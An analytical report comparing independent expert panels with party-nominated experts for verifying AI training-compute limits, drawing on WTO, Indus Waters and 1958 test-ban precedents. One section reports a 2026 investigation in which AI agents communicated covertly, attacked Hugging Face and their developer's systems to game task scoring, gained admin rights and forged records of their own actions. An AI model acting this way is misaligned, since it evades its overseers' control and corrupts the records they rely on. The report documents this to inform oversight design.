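# Expert advisory bodies for verifying commitments on AI training runs: independent panels and party-nominated experts compared

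## What is being verified, and where experts come in

Researchers and campaigners have proposed international limits on the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models, most often a cap on the computing used to train one model. A state is unlikely to accept such a cap unless it can check that its rivals comply. Checking is technical, and chip counts, electricity records and test scores rarely have one obvious interpretation, so whoever decides whether a state or a company broke its commitment will need expert advice. A neutral official can assemble an independent panel for each case, or the parties to the agreement can nominate their own experts. The choice affects who believes the advice and how quickly it arrives, and it may affect whether the dispute can be resolved.

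As of December 2026, no binding international agreement on training runs appears to exist, so this section uses a hypothetical case to show where the experts would come in.

### One run, two readings

Suppose two states have agreed that neither will use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip carries out. A training run is a computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. State A files a declaration (a self-report of what it ran, where and for how long) that puts a training run at 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP. State B thinks the run used 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and therefore broke the agreement.

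They do not disagree about the hardware. Both accept that 30,000 chips worked for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) and that each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. At that peak rate the cluster would have reached

30,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.33 × 10^26 FLOP.

Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. A and B disagree about utilisation, the share of the peak that the run achieves. A's declaration is correct if utilisation is 35 percent, and B's accusation is correct if it is 45 percent, since the run crosses the limit at about 43 percent. A power meter on the building might not help much. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists tamper-detecting power meters as an option but cautions that they cannot show what the chips are computing. To infer utilisation from the meter,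 B would need to know how much power a run of this kind should draw at each level of utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists almost exactly that task among the open research problems.

Suppose B gives way on utilisation, and then learns that A spent another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. This brings the total to 1.12 × 10^26. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, note that researchers disagree about whether to count post-training, and also about whether to count the computing that a model uses once it is in service. An engineer can measure both amounts, but measurement can't settle whether the ceiling covers them, because that depends on what the two states agreed.

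### What a state would have to show

The ceiling in this example is a compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a training run, accept monitoring of it or not carry it out at all. The EU's AI Act already sets a milder threshold, using 10^25 FLOP to define general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. For international agreements, Scholefield and colleagues found proposals that start much lower: 10^21 in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^23 in one by Tolga Bilge, 10^24 in a paper by Robert Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. Bilge would also ban runs above 2.5 × 10^25. A few percentage points of utilisation matter far more for a ban than for a reporting threshold, where crossing the line mostly means extra paperwork.

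These thresholds would also have to change, since better algorithms let developers train a given model with less computation. Miotti and Wasil want states to review the threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who have written on thresholds in domestic regulation, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. Experts would presumably advise on the revisions too, but that is a different task from advising on whether a training run exceeded the threshold. A panel that did both would be judging runs against a number it had recommended.

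Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on declared computing and a search for undeclared computing. For declared computing, the verifier must confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, the verifier must account for everything that known data centres do, then rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. A's run falls on the declared side, where specialists in machine learning probably have most to offer because the parties have a common record to argue over. Finding hidden sites is mainly a job for satellites, informants and intelligence services.

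Some rules would concern a model's abilities instead of its size. Evidence for those comes from model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An agreement might forbid the release of any model that scores above a given level. But Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which rewording the questions can shift the score considerably. Two competent teams could test the same model and get different results, even if both accurately report what they saw.

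As Baker and colleagues point out, even perfect proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations does not show whether the rule addresses the danger that worried people. That question would be outside the remit of a panel in A's case.

### Four jobs

The term "verification" tends to be used for four different jobs at once, which muddles arguments about experts. The first job is collecting evidence. It belongs to an inspectorate, a standing staff who would count A's chips, read the meters and copy the logs. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to get such evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could probably get round the chip features,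 taps and sensors until research advances substantially, but that the methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. An inspectorate set up soon would therefore collect a good deal of testimony and some partial records, which someone would have to interpret.

The members of the expert advisory body take the record and produce a technical finding, which is a statement of fact with its uncertainty. The finding might put A's utilisation at 39 percent, and very probably between 36 and 42. A separate compliance body, which might be a committee of member states, a council or an international authority, decides whether A broke the agreement. This involves questions on which the experts have no special standing, such as whether post-training counts or how to interpret A's refusal to open a building. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat such a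 refusal as grounds for presuming a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation in itself. Enforcement follows the decision and may involve sanctions, a cut in chip supplies, or B's release from its own obligations.

Some proposals deliberately merge these jobs. Scholefield and colleagues would have an international network of government AI safety institutes oversee audits of large models and also give it the authority to pause development. In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would have one agency gather the evidence, interpret it and in effect rule on it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days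 to examine them, with a possible extension of 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations.

That can work inside one country, because the developer must already accept the government's authority. A rival state has no such obligation, so it might let a foreign specialist estimate its utilisation but refuse to let that person halt its training.

Hardware can also make verification harder to separate from enforcement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that computing power, unlike data or algorithms, can be withheld from a user, so states could tie verification to enforcement. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that serve both purposes, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement step. If a panel's finding automatically switched off a cluster, the panel would be deciding the case, even if its terms of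 reference described its role differently.

### Two designs for the expert body

Four questions separate the designs: who nominates the experts, who appoints them, whom they answer to and how long they serve.

| | Ad hoc independent panel | Party-nominated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Someone other than the disputing parties, such as the head of a secretariat | The parties to the agreement |
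| Who appoints | A neutral official or the compliance body | Each party, for its own delegates; the compliance body or secretariat, where it picks a team from the parties' list |
| Whom they answer to | The appointing authority; members serve in a personal capacity and take no government's instructions | Their own government, if they sit as delegates; the compliance body, if the rules have them serve in a personal capacity |
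| How long they serve | One case | One case for a team from a list; a fixed term for members of a committee |

People often treat "ad hoc" and "independent" as one property, but the first describes only how long a body lasts and the second describes who controls its members. A standing body can be independent, as the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts is meant to be. An ad hoc team can also consist entirely of party nominees, for example if a secretariat assembled it for A's case alone from a list of experts nominated by governments. If the attraction of a panel is that no government controls it, a permanent panel offers the same independence without the delay of recruiting people after the accusation.

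Both designs need people that both A and B will tolerate, and there may not be many. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware-based verification particularly attractive when the parties can't identify an auditor they all trust. But using hardware does not avoid the problem of choosing experts.

The same brief calls for multilateral audits of the devices to rule out secret "backdoors", and somebody has to choose the experts who do the auditing. Specialists disagree on whether useful devices are possible. The estimates that the board reports range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

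### What it means to settle a question

An expert body settles a technical question when its finding lets the compliance body decide. This can happen because A and B both accept the finding after reading it, or because the agreement commits them to accept it even if they later disagree with it.

Neither route guarantees that the figure is right. If B never promised to be bound, it can reject even a careful and correct estimate and leave the matter unsettled, whereas a rough estimate can settle it if both states agreed to finality. Acceptance afterwards depends on whether B trusts the particular experts and their reasoning. Finality depends on whether B was willing, before any dispute arose, to bind itself to experts it might not yet be able to name, which makes the rules for picking them very important.

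Suppose the experts report that A's utilisation lay between 37 and 46 percent and that the evidence does not support a narrower range. Even if both states accept this, the compliance body still does not know whether A crossed the line at 43 percent. The outcome then depends on who carries the burden of proof. A is cleared if B must prove a violation, but fails if it must prove its own compliance. The literature on model evaluations is divided on the same question. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The states have to assign the burden when they draft the agreement, because experts cannot do it for them in the middle of a case.

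### Commitments and talks as of December 2026

None of the main commitments in force or under discussion between governments and leading developers caps the size of a training run, though several address training in other ways.

Company pledges mostly concern testing. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have reported evaluations of some dangerous capabilities and refer to such capabilities in their risk policies. Baker and colleagues say that leading companies have in some cases fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety. A joint promise to train more slowly would also face an antitrust obstacle in the United States, where plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

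The most prominent recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company undertakes to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check those controls, to bring in an independent external auditor, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord covers a model's capabilities and behaviour during training, but it sets no limit on FLOP.

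The accord is also a small example of how much can depend on the choice of experts. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it contains no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and no government body selects or approves the auditors. Each company hires and pays its own. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and would aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). In the terms used above, the compliance body is a committee of the company's own board.

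Domestic law is moving towards outside audits. Crowell & Moring mention safety audits in Illinois and new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, pending in Congress, would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. A developer and a regulator could therefore have a dispute much like the one between A and B. However, the threshold determines which developers the law covers, and a developer above it may continue training.

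The United States and China are holding talks on AI, but so far there is little to verify. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September. The White House then announced a standing dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such an exchange would be relevant to model evaluations, but it would fall far short of a right to inspect.

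It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate session. Trump and Xi Jinping did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. That understanding does not concern training runs. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

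The incident channel may come closest to creating a job for technical experts. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that the governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutions. These staff would presumably work for their own governments, so they would be more like party-nominated experts than an independent panel. They would pass on warnings, and nobody has publicly proposed that they rule on disputed ones.

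Work on verification itself remains unofficial. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries in the light of past agreements. The blogger David (in Somerville) thinks the tools are not ready either, as he writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). He disclaims expertise, but his reading fits that of Baker and colleagues. He thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Experts would have fairly little to interpret while the chips were idle, but questions like the one about A's utilisation would return when the data centres reopened for permitted work.

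## The case for ad hoc independent panels

The main argument for an ad hoc independent panel is that its findings are harder to dismiss, because its members owe their places to neither side. If an expert chosen by State A put A's utilisation at 39 percent, State B could dismiss the figure without reading the calculation. B would find it harder to dismiss the same figure from three engineers whom neither state had picked. A also cannot punish the panel's members for an unwelcome answer by declining to reappoint them.

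The appointing authority can also match the members to the dispute. A dispute about utilisation needs people who have run large training clusters and can tell from the logs how long the chips sat idle. If the dispute is about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the panel needs biologists and professional model testers. A permanent committee of twelve might have two members with the right expertise for either dispute, and the other ten would still have a say.

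A new panel has no earlier findings to protect, so it can more easily say that a method is wrong. Suppose a standing committee had accepted a method for estimating utilisation in one case, then learned in the next that the method overestimated it by several percentage points. The committee would have to admit that its first finding was unreliable, perhaps after a state had suffered sanctions because of it.

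These advantages belong to the panel as a whole. Its individual members still have careers, former employers and published opinions, and an appointing authority can screen out only some of the interests these create.

### From complaint to report

No AI agreement yet sets out a procedure for such a panel. The steps below, written for A and B, borrow from World Trade Organization (WTO) practice and from proposals for outside reviews of AI companies.

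1. B files a complaint that identifies the training run and gives reasons for doubting A's declaration. The agreement has to say how much evidence B needs. If it asks for very little, B can use complaints to pry into A's data centres, and if it asks for a lot, B may need records that only A holds.
2. The appointing authority, perhaps the head of the treaty's secretariat, proposes members. A and B have a few weeks to agree on them or suggest others, after which the authority appoints the panel with or without their agreement.
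3. Candidates disclose their employers, funding, advisory work and public positions on the matter. A and B can object with reasons, and the authority rules on the objections.
4. The compliance body writes the terms of reference. It might ask for A's most likely utilisation, with a range, and for the amount of post-training as a separate figure.
5. A opens its records, machines and staff to the panel, which keeps a list of everything it asked for and did not get.
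6. The panel sends the same draft findings to both states.
7. A and B comment in writing on the facts and the method, and the panel answers them. A hearing may follow, at which each side questions the experts.
8. The panel delivers its report, including any dissent, to the compliance body and disbands.

A could try to stall at almost any point, but it has the most leverage at the appointment and access stages. Each of the three cases below tests a different part of the sequence.

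### Hormones in beef

A WTO dispute about beef shows how a neutral appointment can go wrong even when those making it try to be careful. The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. It lost a case over the ban in 1998, funded 17 scientific studies, and adopted a new directive in 2003. The directive kept the ban permanently for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisionally for the other five. The United States and Canada thought this still broke WTO rules and kept up their trade sanctions, so the EC brought a case against them.

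A WTO "panel" is the group of adjudicators who decide a case at first instance, so it corresponds to the compliance body in A and B's agreement. The experts are the scientists whom the adjudicators consult. The WTO's *United States* (2008) reconstructs how the scientists were chosen. It is a report by the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from the adjudicators' decisions.

The adjudicators adopted their procedure for consulting experts on 25 November 2005 and began by asking three international bodies for names. Eleven of the scientists suggested were interested and available. The parties disagreed about them so sharply that the adjudicators asked the parties for names as well, which brought the list to 71. Forty of these were available, and 35 sent in a CV and information about conflicts of interest. One party or another then objected to every candidate but one.

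Under WTO rules on food safety disputes, adjudicators choose experts "in consultation with the parties", so the parties can object to an appointment but cannot block it. On 24 March 2006, the adjudicators in one such dispute appointed six scientists over objections. If the rules had required consent, the case would have stopped at that point. A panel under an AI agreement would need the same power, and the parties would have to grant it before a dispute arose, since a state that has just been accused has little reason to make the appointment easier.

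The EC had wanted the scientists to meet as a group and write a joint report. The adjudicators consulted them individually instead, partly because the scientists worked in different fields and partly to hear minority views that a joint report might omit. The same approach could help with a disputed training run. If two engineers put A's utilisation at 38 percent and a third puts it at 44 percent, the compliance body should probably see both figures, because an average of 40 percent would hide that one expert thinks A broke the limit.

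The EC later complained that the individual answers were irreconcilable. Separate opinions do leave the compliance body with more work, and its members may lack the expertise to decide between two engineers who disagree.

The trouble concerned two of the six, Jacques Boisseau, a former director of France's agency for veterinary medicines, and Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London. Both had served on JECFA, a scientific committee run jointly by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization, which assesses the safety of food additives and drug residues. Boisseau had worked on JECFA's assessments of all six hormones and chaired the 1999 session that reviewed three of them, with Boobis as joint rapporteur. The EC's case rested largely on the claim that JECFA's work was outdated or too limited, which meant the adjudicators had asked two of the people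 responsible for that work to judge criticism of it.

The adjudicators had reasons for choosing two experts who had worked on JECFA's assessments. Only six of the available candidates had extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one party objected to each of those six. People who had worked on the assessments could explain them. Scientists also routinely review challenges to their own results, and because JECFA works by consensus, its conclusions were not those of the two members alone. Canada added on appeal that excluding the two experts would have shrunk an already small pool.

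The Appellate Body accepted that Boisseau and Boobis were highly qualified and that an expert may hold strong views, but it objected to how the adjudicators had used them. Of 62 written questions to the scientists, Boisseau answered 59 and Boobis 45, while the other four answered between 4 and 31 each. Many of the questions went well beyond JECFA's work and concerned whether the EC's risk assessment was sound. In several answers, Boisseau judged the EC's assessment against JECFA's, the standard that the EC disputed.

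The Appellate Body asked whether there was an objective basis for "justifiable doubts" about an expert's independence or impartiality. A disclosed tie should not automatically exclude an expert, but adjudicators must not appoint the person if the doubts are justified. The Appellate Body rejected the EC's complaint about Boobis's funding from pharmaceutical companies because the EC had not shown that those companies had links to makers of the hormones or other veterinary drugs. It also accepted Boisseau's incomplete disclosure statement because his CV supplied the missing information. Both experts were disqualified because they had taken part in the disputed assessments.

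This result is awkward for AI, where discussion of conflicts of interest tends to focus on company money. A researcher who has never taken money from a developer might still have helped write the method A used to count its FLOP. On the Appellate Body's reasoning, that could be a more serious conflict than having once consulted for a chip company with no stake in the case. Conversely, an engineer who used to work for a developer might be acceptable if neither that developer nor its methods were in dispute.

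The two appointments were one of several reasons the Appellate Body reversed the adjudicators' findings against the ban, although it said that they could have been enough by themselves to invalidate the findings. It held that the adjudicators had infringed the EC's right to due process, failed to make an objective assessment, misallocated the burden of proof and applied the wrong legal tests. It could not complete the analysis itself, so in October 2008 the WTO still had no ruling on whether the new ban was lawful.

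Two changes to the procedure might have prevented this. First, the adjudicators could have called Boisseau and Boobis as witnesses on what JECFA did and asked other scientists to judge the EC's assessment. The Appellate Body did not prescribe this division, but it fits the complaint that the questions had strayed beyond JECFA's work. Second, the EC's objection could have been settled sooner. The EC asked the adjudicators to reconsider their choice four days after they announced it, and received a final answer more than two and a half years later. In an AI agreement, a separate official could decide such objections before the panel started work, and the agreement could bar the parties from raising the same objection again.

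A secretariat could solve part of the recruitment problem by keeping a list of people who had already declared their interests and passed security checks. Each state could strike a limited number of names in advance. Unlike for the Kyoto Protocol's review teams, governments would not need to supply the names. But vetting in advance cannot catch every conflict. Membership of JECFA became a disqualification only because of what the EC chose to argue, so the appointing authority would have to check again after reading the complaint.

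A list would not increase the supply of experts either. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers who could check whether an AI company follows its own safety rules. The candidates include accounting firms, law firms, security auditors and organisations that test models, and one option is to pair an accounting firm with a testing organisation. A panel could similarly combine one specialist who has recently left industry, and whose ties are known to everyone, with a majority of academics or retired engineers. The specialist would know where a developer might hide computation, and the majority could overrule them. This seems to me the most realistic answer to the shortage.

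The hormones case used the exchange of comments well. The scientists answered in writing, the parties replied, and they all met on 27 and 28 September 2006, when the parties could question the scientists directly. In the written stage, the Office of the US Trade Representative submitted *Comments of the United States on the Responses of the Scientific Experts* (2006), which opens with the American view of the proper role of experts before turning to their answers. Such comments let a party expose a mistake before it reaches the compliance body, but they also let it reargue the whole case.

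Experts hired for one case have other jobs, which causes delays. According to USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, the adjudicators missed their October 2006 target partly because they had difficulty scheduling a hearing with the parties and the scientists.

### The neutral expert on the Indus

India and Pakistan have used a one-member panel. Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers of the Indus basin between them, either country can take certain technical differences to a neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer. If the two governments cannot agree on a person, the World Bank can make the appointment after consulting both. The expert's decision on matters within his competence is final and binding, so in the terms used for A and B, he is both the expert body and, for a narrow class of questions, the compliance body.

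Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in January 2005 because it believed that India's Baglihar dam, on the Chenab river, would give India too much control over its flow. In May the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer, who delivered his determination on 12 February 2007. One disputed point was pondage, the volume of water that the plant may store to even out its daily and weekly operation. India had designed for 37.5 million cubic metres, Pakistan calculated that the treaty allowed 6.22 million, and Lafitte arrived at 32.56 million. He also told India to lower the top of the dam and raise the intake to the turbines, but he accepted the gated spillway that Pakistan had objected to.

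Baglihar is one of the best precedents for the ad hoc design. The parties disagreed about a quantity, and they had promised in advance to accept the answer calculated by someone neither of them controlled. A dispute about utilisation is similar, except that experts would have only records to inspect once the training run had finished, whereas they can inspect a dam's drawings and, once it is built, the dam itself.

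Later events bear on the objection that ad hoc bodies have no memory. Lafitte had accepted low outlets in the Baglihar dam partly because they let the operator flush out sediment by drawing the reservoir down. In 2013 a court of arbitration, in a dispute over another Indian plant, Kishenganga, ruled that the treaty generally forbids drawing a reservoir down that far. The court treated Lafitte's determination as binding for Baglihar only, so a different rule applied to India's later dams.

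For training runs, a secretariat could reduce inconsistency between panels by keeping every panel's methods and data and requiring each new panel to explain any departure from an earlier method. A new panel could still correct an earlier mistake, which is one reason to appoint it. Even so, panels might reach different answers, and a developer planning its next run might reasonably prefer a rule that doesn't change.

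Appointment was also harder the second time. In 2016, Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration and India asked for a neutral expert in a dispute over Kishenganga and a second plant, Ratle. The World Bank paused both requests that December. It went ahead only in October 2022, when it appointed both a neutral expert, the French engineer Michel Lino, and the chairman of a court. A default appointing authority can resolve a dispute about who should serve, but here the parties disagreed about which body should hear the case, and the Bank was unwilling to choose. A and B should settle that in the text, for example by sending every disputed quantity to the panel first and leaving questions of interpretation to the compliance body.

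India boycotted the court but took part in the proceedings before Lino. He visited both sites in June 2024 and ruled in January 2025 that he was competent to decide. In April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the treaty in abeyance. It then stopped taking part, and Lino decided to continue without it.

No method of choosing experts would have prevented that, because India's reasons had nothing to do with Lino's qualifications or neutrality. Still, Lino had seen the sites and both sides' design data before India left. The host of a panel on a training run might withdraw on the first day, leaving the panel with only A's declaration and whatever B's intelligence services were willing to share.

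### Six days at OpenAI

The nearest precedent in AI comes from inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could exploit flaws in other programs. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days, and they published their findings on 26 August.

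This ad hoc investigation was only partly independent in the sense used here, because the company under investigation chose the investigators. It therefore can't show whether neutral appointment works, but it does show how much a few well-chosen people can find out in a short time and how much that depends on the host.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had turned a software repository into a shared message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for a way to trick the scoring program. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring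 worked. Some also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the team examined contained small forgeries of this kind.

Few people could have done this work in six days, so it supports the claim that an ad hoc body can bring the right skills to a question. The team also tested the evidence that OpenAI supplied. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. A panel in A's case could run a similar check by picking random hours from the power records and looking for matching entries in the training logs.

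The return visits let the team correct a misreading that it might have published if OpenAI had kept to the original two days. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out in a draft that the set was incomplete, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. OpenAI chose these with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team learned only then that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed much of the work.

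OpenAI's control over the scope had subtler effects. The company limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights that might have let them alter the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until 20 July. The team thought it unlikely that the agents had changed anything important, but it had no transcripts from those days and could not check. A and B could have the same problem. If the terms of reference covered only the 90 days of the run, the panel might be unable to find out whether someone had edited the logs on day 95. The terms should cover the custody of the evidence for as long as it has existed.

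Wijk and colleagues also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not take it directly from the company's systems. But they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming.

The team's capacity was as limited as its access. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up roughly 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents missed a large part of the data for one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. One described a deceptive act by an attacking agent without making clear that it was deceptive. The team caught these errors but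 expects that others remain, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose. B would hardly accept a finding about A's training run that A's own model had helped to produce, so a panel would need analysis tools from another source and the computing power to run them.

The financial terms and OpenAI's right to redact raise a further doubt about independence. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The team could state whether the redactions mattered, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

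The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. But METR depends on good relations with the companies it examines, and an ad hoc panel is supposed to lack that kind of standing interest. Members appointed by a treaty secretariat would not need A's invitation to the next case. I think this is the strongest support that the OpenAI investigation gives to neutral appointment, even though that is the one feature the investigation lacked.

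Terms of access agreed in advance could correct several of the other weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a company give its reasons whenever it refuses a request. Under its proposal, the company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators would keep editorial control. The paper proposes a continuing arrangement, but most of these terms would suit a single investigation equally well. Standard contracts would also spare the two sides from negotiating terms during a crisis.

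A host has fair reasons to hesitate. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe a reviewer from Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Their suggested remedies include vetting reviewers, logging every file they open, restricting each person to the systems they need, and escorting them on site. A government with military work on the same cluster would probably insist on more, perhaps that the panel read everything in A's building and take only its calculations away. The panel could still estimate utilisation under those terms, provided that it chose which records to read.

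Agreed terms have force only if A loses something by breaking them. OpenAI could have ended the investigation after two days, and India did withdraw from Lino's proceedings. If refusing access counted against A, as Baker and colleagues suggest, A would have a reason to allow it. Without such a rule, a state that knew its utilisation had been 45 percent would do better to turn the panel away.

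## The case for experts nominated by the parties

A state that rejects an independent panel might still admit engineers it helped choose. Governments care who inspects them even after accepting inspection in principle. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to assign an inspector there. A state would probably want at least as much say over who reads the logs of its largest computing cluster, especially if its military uses the same building.

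Nominees may also start with access and knowledge that a panel would need months to obtain. A's engineers hold A's security clearances, so A could show them records that it would never release to a foreign academic. They know how A's software divides work among 30,000 chips and what usually causes gaps in the logs. An outsider might suspect concealment behind a six-hour gap, while A's engineer would suspect a failed network switch and know which maintenance record to check. The same knowledge would also help A's engineer explain away a gap that did conceal something.

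Nomination can also help after the report is published. If A's own expert signs a finding that utilisation was 44 percent, A's government can reject it only by disowning someone it vouched for. If the finding favours A, B's government can show critics at home that its own expert checked A's figures and accepted them. President Eisenhower similarly said in August 1958 that the main conclusion of a report on detecting nuclear tests was all the more important because Soviet experts had agreed with it.

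How much a government gains from nominating experts depends on the form of nomination, and governments have tried three. A government can send delegates, who speak for their state and take its instructions. It can name a member of a committee that works under common rules and a neutral chair. Or it can put names on a list from which a secretariat picks a team for each case, so the government nominates people without knowing which cases they will judge.

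### Delegates in Geneva, 1958

Delegates wrote the report that pleased Eisenhower. The United States had refused to discuss a nuclear test ban until there was a way to police it, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. Eisenhower proposed technical talks to resolve the disagreement, and scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which would detect sound waves, earth tremors and radio signals and collect radioactive debris. Inspectors would visit the sites of events that the network could not identify.

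Seven weeks was fast, given that the two governments had made no progress on the subject in more than a decade. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, describes how the delegates reached agreement. When the Soviets proposed optimistic ranges for detecting explosions by sound, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western draft with minor changes. They resisted longer when the West proposed using planes to collect debris, because they feared spying, and they insisted that ground stations were enough. They held up this part for several weeks, apparently while waiting for instructions from Moscow, and then agreed that planes could occasionally fly over national territory if the country concerned supplied the aircraft and took foreign observers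 on board.

An independent panel could have recommended those flights, but it could not have shown that Moscow would tolerate them. Delegates can consult their governments, so their agreement on a method can also show that a state is willing to accept it. If an engineer from A accepted a particular meter on A's power supply after calling the ministry, that would suggest that A's government would allow the meter, as well as that the meter was technically sound.

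The delegates agreed on the size of the network partly by relaxing the requirement it had to meet. Underground explosions were the hardest to identify because they resemble earthquakes. The Western scientists calculated that policing explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, would require about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested designing the network for five kilotons instead. For this it wanted 160 to 170 stations and the Soviets wanted 130, but shortly before the end of the talks the Soviets accepted the Western figure. The network would still detect a one-kiloton underground explosion, but it could distinguish only a small share of such explosions from earthquakes. How much undetected cheating a treaty can tolerate is a political judgement, and in this case scientists made a good part of that judgement.

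Scoville wrote for one of the governments involved, and in his account most of the progress came from the Soviets accepting Western science. He does write that the Soviets seemed technically stronger, relative to the West, on radio signals than in any other discussion, though they had no specific data to support their theory. He also describes a Saturday meeting about high-altitude explosions that was meant to take minutes but ran from ten in the morning until after eight in the evening, with neither side giving way. The West dropped its demand at the next session, to the dismay of the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, whose delegation had spent Sunday writing papers against it.

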